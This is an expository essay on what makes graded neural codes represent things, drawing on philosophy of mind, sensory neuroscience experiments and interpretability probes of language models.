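# Content in graded neural codes, and how it is read from the activity of brains and learned networks

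## Graded codes and the question of what they mean

A graded code, which some writers call an analogue code, is a set of physical states in which similar states go with similar values of some quantity. The needle of a fuel gauge is a simple example, since it turns a little further when the tank holds a little more petrol. Nervous systems contain many graded codes, and researchers have also found them in artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers in both fields commonly say that such a state represents its quantity, for example that the firing of a cell represents pressure, or that a list of numbers inside a language model represents a date. Philosophers of mind have long asked what has to be true for such a description to be right, since many things in nature vary with other things without meaning anything.

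A touch neuron might fire 10 spikes (brief electrical pulses) a second when something presses on a fingertip with one unit of pressure, 20 at two units and 30 at three. These numbers are invented, and real neurons are less tidy. A plot of the neuron's average response against the pressure is its tuning curve, here a straight line. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the firing as a physical event in a cell, from its content, which is what the firing represents, if it represents anything. The content of 20 spikes a second is presumably that the pressure is now two units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles as acting on one another and eventually producing behaviour, and content as the outside condition that makes this activity understandable.

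A firing rate that has content can be wrong. Suppose the skin is inflamed, and the neuron fires 30 spikes a second under one unit of pressure. If that rate has the content "three units", the firing is a misrepresentation, a vehicle that occurs when its content does not hold. If the rate has no content, a physiologist could still explain why the cell fired fast, but the firing would not be an error.

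A naive theory says that a state means whatever causes it, so a brain state means *dog* because dogs cause it. Such a theory struggles to explain how a state can be wrong. A firm press on healthy skin and a light press on inflamed skin both cause 30 spikes a second, so the theory seems to allow that the rate means "three units, or one unit on inflamed skin" and is correct in both cases. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a test that any theory of representation has to pass. One influential family of replies appeals to function, or what evolution or learning shaped the state to do.

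### The scrambled code

Before worrying about error, researchers usually establish that a state varies with the quantity at all. The standard measure is mutual information, which compares the uncertainty about the stimulus X before anyone looks at the response R with the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(R;X) = H(X) − H(X|R)

The entropy H measures uncertainty, and H(X|R) is the entropy of the stimulus X once the response R is known. For a stimulus with a few possible values, the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the general definitions.

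Suppose the example has a fourth pressure, with a rate of 40, and that all four pressures are equally likely and the neuron is perfectly reliable. Each pressure has probability 1/4, so H(X) = −4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Each rate corresponds to exactly one pressure, so knowing the rate leaves no uncertainty about the pressure. H(X|R) is therefore 0, and the firing rate carries 2 bits of information about the pressure.

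Now keep the four rates but change which pressure each one goes with.

| Pressure (units) | Orderly code (spikes a second) | Scrambled code (spikes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |

The mutual information is again 2 bits, as it is for all 24 ways of assigning four rates to four pressures. Only two of the 24, rising and falling, give neighbouring pressures neighbouring rates. The scrambled code in the table reverses the similarities, so that neighbouring pressures have rates at least 20 spikes apart and pressures that are not neighbours have rates only 10 apart. The orderly code is graded only because its rates preserve the order of the pressures, and mutual information does not measure this.

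The difference matters if cells further along the nerve pathway respond alike to firing rates of 10 and 20, and alike to 30 and 40. Either code then loses one bit. In the orderly code, the remaining bit separates light presses (one or two units) from heavy ones (three or four). In the scrambled code, it separates odd numbers of units from even ones, and it is hard to see how an animal would use that. The difference also matters when fitting a straight line to predict pressure from firing rate. The line fits the orderly code perfectly. In the scrambled code, the correlation between rate and pressure is zero, so the best line is flat and predicts 2.5 units at every rate.

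Mutual information does depend on how a code lays out its responses. If the four rates had been 10, 11, 12 and 13, a little noise in the firing would have reduced the total to well below 2 bits. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two noisy neurons whose joint responses to 30 evenly spaced stimuli lay along a line, then folded the line so that its halves ran close together. Each stimulus stayed as easy to distinguish from its neighbours as before, but the information fell because noise now made stimuli from opposite halves easy to confuse. For continuous stimuli and noisy responses, *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact equation relating the information a population carries to a set of distances between stimuli, where a larger distance means that the responses distinguish the stimuli more reliably.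 One of its examples compares two equally steep tuning curves, one that only rises and one that rises and then falls. The rising curve carries more information, because a response on the other curve could come from a stimulus on either side of the peak. In these results, the information depends on how far apart the responses lie relative to the noise. Reshuffling the same four rates over four equally likely pressures doesn't change those distances, so noise in the firing reduces the information in both touch codes equally.

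Kriegeskorte and Wei use representational geometry, the full table of distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli. Their treatment of neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge also shows that codes can be more or less graded. If each neuron responds only to a narrow band of orientations, two edges 30 degrees apart may drive entirely different cells, and their responses are then as far apart as those to edges at right angles. With broad tuning, the responses to the 30-degree pair overlap and are much closer together.

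A test that neuroscientists commonly use has the same limit. Researchers rule out a proposed code if it transmits less information about the stimulus than the animal's behaviour does, because such a code cannot account for the behaviour. Victor and Nirenberg, who describe the test, do not think it ideal. For example, the scrambled code passes whenever the orderly code does.

Mutual information is also symmetrical. If one variable carries information about another, the second carries just as much about the first, as *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out with the example of smoke and fire. Representation is not symmetrical in this way, since a neuron may represent the pressure on a fingertip without the pressure representing the neuron.

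### From carrying information to using it

The same issues arise for learned networks, whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer's rules. Each layer of such a network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activations, or hidden state, and plays the role that firing rates play in a brain. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. A feature is a direction or component of the activations that researchers label, for example as "positive sentiment". Williams and colleagues observe that people in the field also use the word for the property in the input, which conflates vehicle and content. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state directly and watch what changes downstream.

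A successful probe shows that activations carry information, but what else it shows is "less obvious", as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) puts it. Part of the trouble is that researchers mean different things when they call a state a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four aspects of representation that tend to be conflated, and illustrates them with a rat looking for food in a maze.

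A state in the rat's brain carries information if it depends statistically on some feature of the maze. The information is useful if it bears on what the rat is trying to do, so usefulness is relative to a task. The texture of the walls makes no difference to finding the way through, but it matters to a rat that wants to climb out. Whether the information is usable depends on its format. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but in so tangled a form that the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. Researchers commonly count a format as usable if a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum, can recover the quantity. By that standard the scrambled touch code is unusable, even though it carries 2 bits. The standard is a convention, though, and Baker and colleagues stress that usability depends on the decoder. Someone with the key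 can use an encrypted file, and a cell with the right non-linear response could unscramble the touch code. Finally, the information is actually used if the state has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

Wall texture may be decodable from a rat's brain activity even when it has no bearing on the rat's task. Information may also be both decodable and relevant to the task, yet have no effect on the animal's behaviour. Only evidence about causes can rule this out. The case that the monkey brain region MT represents motion is strong because researchers who interfered with it changed the monkeys' judgements about which way a field of dots was drifting.

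Baker and colleagues describe three levels of representation, on which a representation is a state that carries information, a state whose information is usable, or a state that the system uses. They hold that each level suits some research. The first is easy to meet, since a person's heart rate then represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunshine. It also can't account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that they misrepresent where the object is. But their visual states depend on the scene as closely as before, so by the first level's standard there is no error. The first level also doesn't determine what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, so they carry information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects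 and fine texture all at once.

Considering what a neural response is for and how it is used helps explain how it can be wrong. Many people see a face in an electrical outlet. If only information mattered, the brain's face-responsive area might as well represent "face or outlet" and be right every time. But if its task is to spot other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. Similarly, when a hand closes on empty air, the error is that some internal state had effects that would have suited a solid object within reach. Task and use are less helpful in settling exactly what a response represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving things and drives the snap of the tongue, but whether its activity means *food* or *small moving object* is still disputed.

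At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the group put up a poster and asked visitors which level they worked at. Some placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and no one did the reverse. The poll was informal and included only people who stopped by, but the result is roughly what one would expect if evidence of use is harder to get than evidence of information.

### Harding's conditions for networks

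Researchers can record and change any number in a learned network, which makes it unusually easy to test how the network uses information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions that philosophers widely accept into experiments. Under these conditions, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

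A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property. To show that the system uses this information, the experimenter weakens it while disturbing everything else as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two nearer to 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it might be doing the task worse, but not because it had lost information about number. Leaving everything else undisturbed is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties, so an intervention on number may also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence.

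Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter can test this by changing the model's activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation.

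Yetman accepts conditions close to those on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. That condition assumes that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, and he replies that neither is always true. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down gets reliably lost, and someone whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else does fine by sticking to the highways. Both points seem right, and they count against treating Harding's experiment as a complete test, since correcting the side streets on the second map would not help that driver. But the second example depends on the map being wrong about the side streets, so it undermines the use of failure as the sign of error while leaving intact the requirement that error be possible.

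### Four questions

Anyone who claims that a graded code represents something, in a brain or in a network, can be asked four things.

A tuning curve or a probe can show which activity varies with which property, over the range of stimuli that the researchers tried. The results should include whether similar states go with similar values, since the number of bits does not determine this.

Does anything use the variation? Here the best evidence comes from interventions, and from changes in behaviour that fit the supposed content.

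The state can be wrong only if there is a standard it can fail to meet, whether that standard comes from a task, from training or from evolution. A correlation alone does not provide such a standard.

When several quantities vary together, a graded response could be about any of them. Pressing harder on a fingertip also pushes the skin in further, and the touch neuron's firing rate rises with both force and depth. To separate the two, an experimenter has to find or build cases in which one changes and the other stays constant. Where two properties cannot be separated, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them a network represents.

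## Bee dances, lanterns and thermometers

These questions are easier to approach through signals whose meaning few people dispute. At the outbreak of the American Revolution, Paul Revere arranged for lanterns to show how the British army was coming, one if by land and two if by sea. The number of lanterns didn't represent an amount of anything, so the signal would have worked as well with the meanings swapped. If the lookouts had instead hung a single lantern and made it brighter for a larger army, a slightly brighter light would have meant a slightly larger army.

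In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, the philosopher Shea uses this pair of examples, which comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith, to distinguish three kinds of signalling system. Revere's actual lanterns were a nominal code, in which all that matters about two signals is whether they are the same or different. Vervet monkeys also have a nominal code, with different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards that make the monkeys hearing them look up, look down or climb. Similarities between the calls don't correspond to similarities between the predators. Elisabeth Camp, whose comparison Shea adopts, observes that the monkeys could equally well have had one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism.

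The brightness scheme is what Shea calls an organised family. A family is a set of signals of which only one occurs at a time, such as the possible brightnesses of one lantern. It is organised if a single rule gives every signal its content, and gives similar contents to similar signals. Honeybees have such a code. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the more it waggles, the further away the nectar is. Shea simplifies the dance so that four waggles mean 400 metres, which suggests a rule of 100 metres a waggle. Waggles come in whole numbers, so an organised family need not be continuous, although some philosophers reserve the word "analogue" for continuous codes.

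Maps belong to Shea's remaining kind, structural representation. On a map, the gap between two dots represents the distance between two towns, so a relation between parts of the map has content too. Shea's example from the brain is the rat's place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells also fire in chains when the rat is not travelling, and each chain corresponds to a possible route. Shea suggests that when one cell sets off another, this represents the two places as near each other. The brain could then find the shortest route by picking the shortest chain.

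Shea denies that the relation between two bee dances represents anything, even though it matches a relation between distances, as on a map. A dance of six waggles has two more than a dance of four, and the nectar it indicates is 200 metres further away. But a bee in the hive responds to the number of waggles in a single dance, which determines how far she flies. On the usual account of bee behaviour, no bee responds to the difference between two dances, so the difference has no effects that a meaning could explain. If bees compared two dances and set off for the nearer flowers, the relation would affect their behaviour, as Shea requires of a structural representation.

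Ruth Millikan has a different reason for thinking that the dance has meaningful parts. She counts its place and time as parts of the signal because they contribute to its message. Shea replies that, for these to count as parts, the bees would have to respond to relations between them, such as the interval between two dances, and nothing suggests that they do.

### Thermometers in and out of order

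A bath thermometer that turns from blue to red as the water warms is another of Shea's organised families, and he holds that it is no more a map than the bee dance is. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, argues that thermometers and maps are the same type of representation. He begins with a definition. Take a device that represents some quantity Q, such as temperature. It is an analogue representation of Q, with resolution r, if it meets three conditions:

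- Some property P of the device, such as the height of a column of liquid, specifies how much of Q there is.
- P is a monotonic function f of Q that preserves order, so that if a < b, then f(a) ≤ f(b).
- Whenever P rises or falls, Q has risen or fallen too, but Q can change by as much as r without P changing.

Maley's example is a thermometer that covers 0 to 100 °C with a column that rises from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 1 cm, so that r is one degree. The column has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so many temperatures share a height and the mapping cannot be one-to-one. Maley therefore asks for a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves order but may send many things to one, while some other writers ask for an isomorphism, which pairs things off exactly. The resolution has to be counted from the last step, because warming from 20.9 to 21.1 degrees moves the column even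 though the change is far less than a degree.

The requirement to preserve order rules out very little until someone specifies which order. Imagine a thermometer that shows 0 °C as 12 cm, 1 °C as 44 cm and 2 °C as 5 cm. This breaks the ordinary order of heights, because 2 degrees is warmer than 1 degree but 5 cm is shorter than 44 cm. However, it preserves an invented order in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 comes before 5. We can invent such an order for any one-to-one assignment of heights to temperatures by listing the heights in the order of their temperatures. If invented orders counted, the scrambled touch code in the previous section would be as graded as the orderly one.

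Maley answers that the mapping must preserve the order the magnitudes already have. One height is greater than another, and one temperature higher than another, whatever anyone stipulates. He grants that the scrambled thermometer might still be a representation, just not an analogue one. That seems right, so a code can have content, and be wrong, without being graded. A person with a printed key could use the scrambled thermometer to tell the temperature, and would be misled if the column stuck at 44 cm on a freezing day.

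A state doesn't have content just because it is graded. Maley has a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office whose temperature rises and falls with the air's, but the statue doesn't represent the temperature of anything. His definition sorts representations into types once there are independent grounds for calling them representations, and he says he is not explaining what makes something a representation.

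Maley connects thermometers to maps by asking what the represented quantity varies over. The temperature a thermometer shows varies over time. The light a photograph records varies over two dimensions of space, and each point of the photograph is darker or lighter depending on how dark or light the scene was there. A grid of thermometers read at one moment would be a heat map, and a series of photographs is a film. On this view, a thermometer and a map differ in their dimensions, but both work by preserving the order of magnitudes from smaller to larger. Marco Facchin, whose classification Maley discusses, puts them in separate types, partly because he counts a map as a single vehicle but each height of a thermometer's column as a separate one. Maley finds it strange to count one thermometer as many vehicles but a heat map made from many thermometers as one.

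The heat map can also support Shea. A traveller who looks up the reading for one town uses the map as a list. A forecaster who looks for places where neighbouring readings differ sharply uses a relation between readings. The map has the same order for both, but only the forecaster relies on it. Maley himself says that a preserved relation is useful if some mechanism can detect it and draw a conclusion from it, and Shea thinks the bees fail to meet this condition. Maley sorts by what a mapping preserves, while Shea sorts by what the users of the signals respond to. Maley's definition is a good way to establish that a code is graded, but Shea's distinction is needed to establish whether anything uses the relations it preserves.

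Maley describes place cells as laid out so that nearby cells represent nearby places. Artiga reports in *Understanding Structural Representations* that they have little or no such layout, and that two neighbouring cells are no more likely to represent nearby places than any other two. The distance between places corresponds to how readily the cells activate one another. Maley could keep his thesis by treating that as the relevant magnitude, but researchers found it by looking at how the cells affect each other, and could not have found it from the cells' positions.

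### Rules and lucky tables

A thermometer can pass Maley's test by accident. In *The Structure of Analog Representation*, Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) imagine someone who assigns 100 temperatures to 100 heights of mercury one at a time and at random. By luck, every height gets the temperature it would have on an ordinary thermometer, so the natural order is preserved. The chance of this is one in 100 factorial, a number with 158 digits. Lee and colleagues hold that only the ordinary thermometer is analogue, because its contents come from the rule that taller means warmer, while the other's come from a table.

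They distinguish analogue from symbolic codes by the rule that maps vehicles to contents, which they call the interpretation function. Neither the vehicles nor the contents determine which kind a code is. A spy and a geologist might tap the same pattern on a desk, the spy to send Morse code and the geologist to show how a seismic wave behaved, but only the geologist's taps are analogue. Clocks with hands and clocks with digits both represent the times of day, but only those with hands are analogue.

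In a thermometer, the rule can come from the maker or the user. Lee and colleagues stay largely neutral about what rules are, so they leave open what plays the part of the rule in an animal, where nobody drew up a rule or a table. Shea says the mechanism does. He too says it isn't enough for similar signals to happen to have similar contents, as they might in a system with thirteen separate mechanisms. In the bees, one mechanism responds to all the dances. An experimenter could therefore look for the difference between a rule and a table that is orderly by chance. If there are thirteen mechanisms, damaging one should leave the responses to the other twelve signals unchanged, whereas changing a single shared mechanism should shift the responses to all of them.

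Rules also allow a code to be more or less graded. Lee and colleagues describe a population map with 100 shades of red, on which darker means denser except that the two darkest shades are swapped. Their measure, analogue mirroring, is the size of the largest part of a system that follows its rule without exception, divided by the size of the whole. Removing one shade and one density removes the fault, so the map scores 99/100. A map with randomly assigned shades scores zero because it has no rule, not because its shades are out of order. Even the scrambled touch code has two of its four pressures in order with their rates (two units go with 10 spikes and three units with 40), so counting alone would have given it a half.

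A system may also be partly graded and partly nominal. In another example from Lee and colleagues, ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes for three bands of population. The sizes are graded, while the letters are arbitrary. They define the analogue purity of such a system as the number of graded distinctions divided by the total number of graded and nominal distinctions, which is 3/13 here. With ten sizes for ten levels of population, it rises to 10/20.

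### When a detector resembles a map

Much of the interest in structural representation comes from William Ramsey's argument that internal maps and models represent things, whereas detectors, which he calls receptors, merely react to them. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, replies that there is no such distinction. He argues from two theories that are meant to fall on opposite sides of it. On Randy Gallistel's theory of structural representation, an inner system represents an outer one if it preserves the outer system's order, causal influence from outside keeps the two aligned, and the organism uses the match to guide its behaviour. On Fred Dretske's theory of detectors, an inner state represents a condition if it depends causally on that condition and has come to control behaviour because of that dependence.

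The only thing Gallistel requires that Dretske does not is preserved order, and Morgan argues that detectors preserve order anyway. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in proportion to the temperature, and neurons that help the fruit fly avoid heat fire in proportion to it. Even a warning light with two states preserves a very simple order. Morgan says the oil light on a dashboard is as much a measuring instrument as the fuel gauge; it just makes fewer distinctions. He concludes that "Receptors just are structural representations."

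Biological clocks are his test case. Nearly all organisms on Earth, including plants, have an internal cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel and Dretske both count these clocks as representations under their own theories. The Somalian cavefish has lived without sunlight for millions of years, and its 47-hour cycle no longer follows anything outside the fish. Neither theory counts that cycle as a representation.

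Maley agrees that some detectors are coarsened scales but doubts that all of them are. In an example he discusses, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro coarsen a spring scale until it makes a single jump at 100 kg, and it then works as a detector of heavy objects. Maley compares two ways of stopping a supermarket conveyor belt when the milk reaches the end. One uses a sensor that measures the distance to the carton and switches off below some threshold. This sensor could give a finer reading of the distance, so it is a limiting case of an analogue device. The other uses a light beam, which can't be refined in this way because the carton either interrupts it or doesn't.

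Artiga thinks that Morgan and his opponents are probably using different definitions of structural representation. On a broad definition, a system has a structural representation if a structural match helps to explain how it uses its individual states. Detectors easily meet that definition. Artiga's example is a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when a hunting bat is calling and otherwise stays nearly silent. On a narrower definition, the system must also use the relations between its states. The test is to weaken the match between the relations, while keeping each state tied to its own condition in the world, and see whether the system does worse. If the cricket's cell normally fires 50 times faster when a bat is calling than when none is, and a drug makes that 100 times, the cricket will escape from bats as well as before, so the cell doesn't meet the narrower definition.

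Artiga's treatment of graded detectors is less convincing. He considers a photoreceptor whose firing rate follows the brightness of the light. On his view, a list of every firing rate, the brightness it goes with and its downstream effects would explain the cell's success without mentioning any relations between rates. The rates could be swapped without harm, so long as each still went with one brightness. But this holds only if their downstream effects are swapped too. In a real organised family, the effects come from one mechanism that responds similarly to similar rates, so they can't be reassigned one at a time. Shuffling the rates would then make the animal respond to dim light as if it were bright. That harm wouldn't show that anything responds to the relation between two rates, so Artiga is right that the photoreceptor is not a map. But it would show that the cell is not a list either,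 which is the reason for Shea's intermediate kind.

The narrower definition still includes some very simple mechanisms. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar relies on a link between two inner states that matches a stable link between colour and food, and it forages poorly if a child has painted the flowers. Shea's own requirement is stricter still, because a further component must respond to the relation. Artiga thinks simple associative learning probably doesn't meet it.

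The same test applies to the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley cites this layout as a clear case of structural representation. Artiga points out that the layout may exist only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells around while keeping their connections would not change what the animal sees, and nothing would be using the layout as a map. Maley concedes that a preserved order of this kind only makes something a candidate for being a representation, and that researchers need other evidence that it is one.

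### What organisation adds

According to Shea, organised families of signals have several advantages over lists of separate signals. They need less machinery, because one mechanism replaces many. This advantage can't be decisive, since the mantis shrimp plausibly has a separate detector for each of a dozen colours and no common scale for them. But a separate mechanism for every distance at which nectar might be found would be unwieldy.

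They also tolerate noise. In the touch codes of the previous section, if a cell downstream misreads the firing rate by 10 spikes a second, its estimate of the pressure is off by one unit in the orderly code. In the scrambled code, the same misreading confuses two units with four, four with one, or one with three, an average error of two and a third units. Noise removes the same number of bits from either code, but the mistakes are smaller in the orderly one. A small mistake often does no harm, for instance when an animal only has to choose the larger of two collections.

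An organised family also works for values that have never come up before. Suppose no bee found nectar at 400 metres while the dance was evolving. If a bee finds some there today and dances four waggles, the others will fly the right distance. Shea says this is no accident, because evolution shaped a mechanism that turns the number of waggles into a distance, though he claims this only within a system's overall range. A list would have no entry for four. The lucky thermometer of Lee and colleagues has the same weakness, since the agreement between its table and the ordinary rule doesn't determine how to read a height that the table leaves out.

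Organised families can be combined in computation, as when one neuron adds the firing rates of two others, and he thinks other philosophers have missed this advantage.

The organisation of a family of signals also bears on what they mean. Many theories of content hold that a state's meaning depends on its causes and effects. In an organised family, those causes and effects follow one pattern across all the states, so Shea expects a theory of content to assign all their meanings by one rule. He admits that a proper defence would need a full theory of content. If he is right, the first four-waggle dance already meant 400 metres, although no such dance had ever gone with nectar at that distance, and it would have been false if the nectar was at 200 metres. A new alarm call from a vervet monkey, by contrast, would have no meaning until something tied it to a danger. Organisation can extend content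 to signals that have never occurred, but only where other signals in the family already have content.

### Too many possible contents

The claim that organised families suit certain computations is open to what philosophers call a liberality objection. If contents can be assigned to states in any way one likes, any mechanism suits an enormous number of computations. For example, a circuit that raises the touch neuron's firing rate by 10 spikes a second adds one unit of pressure under the orderly code. Under the scrambled code, the same circuit turns two units into four, four into one and one into three, so it adds two and subtracts five if the total exceeds four. Other assignments would yield other functions. A related objection to theories of computation is that a wall or a bucket of water has enough physical states to count as running any program. If every mechanism suits every computation,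 saying that the bees' mechanism suits distances explains nothing.

Shea replies by constraining which assignments count. The vehicle's property must be causally real, meaning that similar values of it have similar causes and effects. This excludes the invented ordering of heights, unless some mechanism responds to heights in that order. The system must also be able to exploit some relation between the vehicles and the candidate contents, such as a correlation. Morgan mentions the worry that a rat's inner map might match some arrangement of stars in Andromeda as well as it matches the rat's surroundings. The cells do not vary with the stars, so on Shea's account the stars are not a candidate. Finally, Shea looks to the task the system performs.

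The task has to belong to the system. Ramsey at one point suggests that what researchers are trying to explain determines what an inner map represents. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have represented nothing in particular until scientists studied the rats. Evolution or learning can give an animal a task that doesn't depend on an observer.

This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, because it removes nearly all of the arbitrary assignments using facts about causes and correlations that researchers can check. It is much weaker as a way of fixing content. Shea writes that the constraints on causes and correlations will not give unique contents, "Far from it", and he relies on the task and other constraints to settle the rest. He also separates the computations that a mechanism could serve from those it is actually used for, and leaves the latter for a finished theory of content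 to determine.

The number of waggles in a bee's dance affects how far the other bees fly, so the dance meets the causal constraint. The number correlates with the distance to the nectar, but also with anything else that grows with distance, such as flight time. The task is to get bees to the flowers, and in still air a message about either distance or flight time would work equally well. A steady headwind separates the two, because it lengthens the flight without moving the flowers. If bees that had flown out against the wind danced more waggles, that would be evidence that the dance tracks time. But the other bees would reach the flowers by flying into the same wind for that long, so their success would not show whether the dance was about distance or time.

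## Firing rates in the sense of touch

The touch neuron in the first section was invented, but physiologists have recorded graded responses from single nerve fibres for a century. In *The impulses produced by sensory nerve-endings*, Adrian and Zotterman (1926) cut away parts of a small frog muscle until only one working stretch receptor remained. They then hung weights from the muscle and recorded the electrical impulses in its nerve. Heavier weights made the impulses more frequent but did not change their size.

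When the weight on the muscle stayed the same, the impulses became less frequent over time. This led Adrian and Zotterman to the idea that receptors adapt to a stimulus. Many sensory neurons adapt in this way, which keeps them sensitive to changes.

Adaptation makes a firing rate ambiguous. In another invented example, a one-gram weight produces 40 impulses a second at first and 20 after ten seconds, while a half-gram weight produces 20 at first. A rate of 20 then occurs both when a half-gram weight has just arrived and when a one-gram weight has been in place for ten seconds. If 20 impulses a second means "half a gram", the rate misrepresents the weight in the second case. If the rate represents something closer to a recent change in load, the decline may not be an error. A plot of rate against load leaves out time, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

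In 2001 Adrienne Fairhall and colleagues described a more elaborate case in the fly. One large cell in the fly's visual system fires faster as the scene moves faster in a particular horizontal direction. The experimenters showed the fly randomly varying motion, switching between a narrow range of velocities and a wide one. After each switch, the cell's response curve stretched or shrank to match the new range. In an invented example, 60 spikes a second might correspond to 10 degrees a second when velocities seldom exceed 20, and to 50 degrees a second when they often reach 100. A downstream cell that received only those 60 spikes could not distinguish slow motion from fast. But the spikes also carried information about the range, in their overall rate and in the pattern of intervals between them. Someone with a longer stretch of the recording could therefore work out the range and then the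 velocity.

### Brette's objection

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that cases like these reveal a general mistake, the habit of describing neurons as encoding things. He criticized this habit in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) and replied to commentaries from scientists and philosophers in *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019). An experimenter who finds that a rate encodes a load already knows the load, whereas the animal has only the spikes. Researchers often explain adaptation as a way for a neuron to transmit more information. Brette objects that a changing code yields more information only to someone who knows how it has changed. He asks for evidence that the animal compensates exactly for the change without independent access to the stimulus.

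Fairhall's result answers part of this, because the spikes contain all the information the fly would need to compensate, but it is not evidence that the fly does so.

Brette's objection to the usual definition of a neural code is harder to dismiss. Some cells in the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, but it would be odd to say that they encode running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, reply that running speed is the wrong variable and that no reasonable analysis would choose it. Brette points out that they don't explain what makes an analysis reasonable. They define a neural code as the set of rules that map sensory events to neuronal activity, which gives no reason to exclude the heart cells.

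Garson, another commentator, defends the coding metaphor on historical grounds. He doubts that, without the metaphor, Adrian could have asked how a nerve's firing depends on the stimulus. Brette replies that meteorologists ask how rain depends on air pressure, though nobody thinks the rain encodes the pressure.

Two other commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, see a threat of regress. They argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows about both the code and the thing encoded. If the brain contains such an interpreter, its understanding has to be explained in turn. But an animal can use a signal without understanding it, as when a bee flies further after a longer dance without knowing how waggles relate to metres. De Wit and colleagues suggest asking what the brain could decode, rather than what the experimenter can. Brette objects that this is still a metaphor, since the brain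 doesn't turn its activity back into a description of the stimulus. He is right about the word "decode", but we can ask without that word whether later processes depend on the rate.

One of Brette's examples shows why the question matters. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds partly by the difference in loudness between the two ears. Researchers found cells in the brainstem whose firing rate rose steadily with this difference, and for decades the standard account was that these cells encoded it. In 2018 Franken and colleagues reported that earlier experimenters had recorded local cells instead of the principal cells, which send signals on to other areas. The principal cells were easy to miss because they fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

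deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, describe an imaginary version of the same error. Two neurons in the visual area MT respond identically to moving stimuli, but one of them has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Its tuning curve is as good as its neighbour's, yet nothing it does can affect the animal, so it represents motion only to the experimenter. In another of their examples, a cell responds to complex features of sounds, but during sleep the only effect of its firing is to startle the animal when there is a loud noise. They conclude that for the sleeping animal it represents no more than the onset of a loud noise.

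They also describe a way to test whether the brain uses a neuron's activity without disturbing the neuron. Neurons are noisy, so two cells with the same tuning will fire slightly differently on each trial. If one cell drives the animal's choice and the other has no axon, only the first cell's random fluctuations will correlate with the choice. If the two cells share the same noise, this method fails and the experimenter has to disturb them.

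### Electrical pulses in place of a vibration

People feel a flutter when something vibrates against the skin about 5 to 50 times a second (Hz). Ranulfo Romo's laboratory in Mexico trained monkeys to compare two such vibrations on a fingertip, separated by a delay. The monkey had to indicate whether the second was faster or slower than the first.

Signals from the fingertip reach the primary somatosensory cortex. In its area 3b, some cells adapt quickly and fire in time with a flutter vibration. Further along the pathway, in the secondary somatosensory cortex, some cells fire faster as the vibration's frequency rises and others fire more slowly, a pattern that *Acoustic Flutter Processing in the Inferior Colliculus of Awake Marmosets* calls complementary rate coding. Having both kinds of cell could help when rates are ambiguous, because if tiredness or adaptation lowered all the rates by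 the same amount, the difference between the two kinds would stay the same.

These results are evidence that firing varies with frequency. To test whether the firing also guides the monkey's choice, the experimenters inserted fine electrodes among the quickly adapting cells of area 3b. They applied the first vibration to the fingertip as usual but replaced the second with a train of small electrical pulses to the cortex, so the monkey had to compare the vibration with the pulses.

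The monkeys reliably indicated whether the pulses were faster or slower than the vibration, even though both frequencies changed from trial to trial. If the first vibration had always been the same, a monkey could have ignored it and judged the second frequency against a fixed cut-off. As far as their choices showed, the monkeys responded to the pulses just as they would have to a second vibration on the skin.

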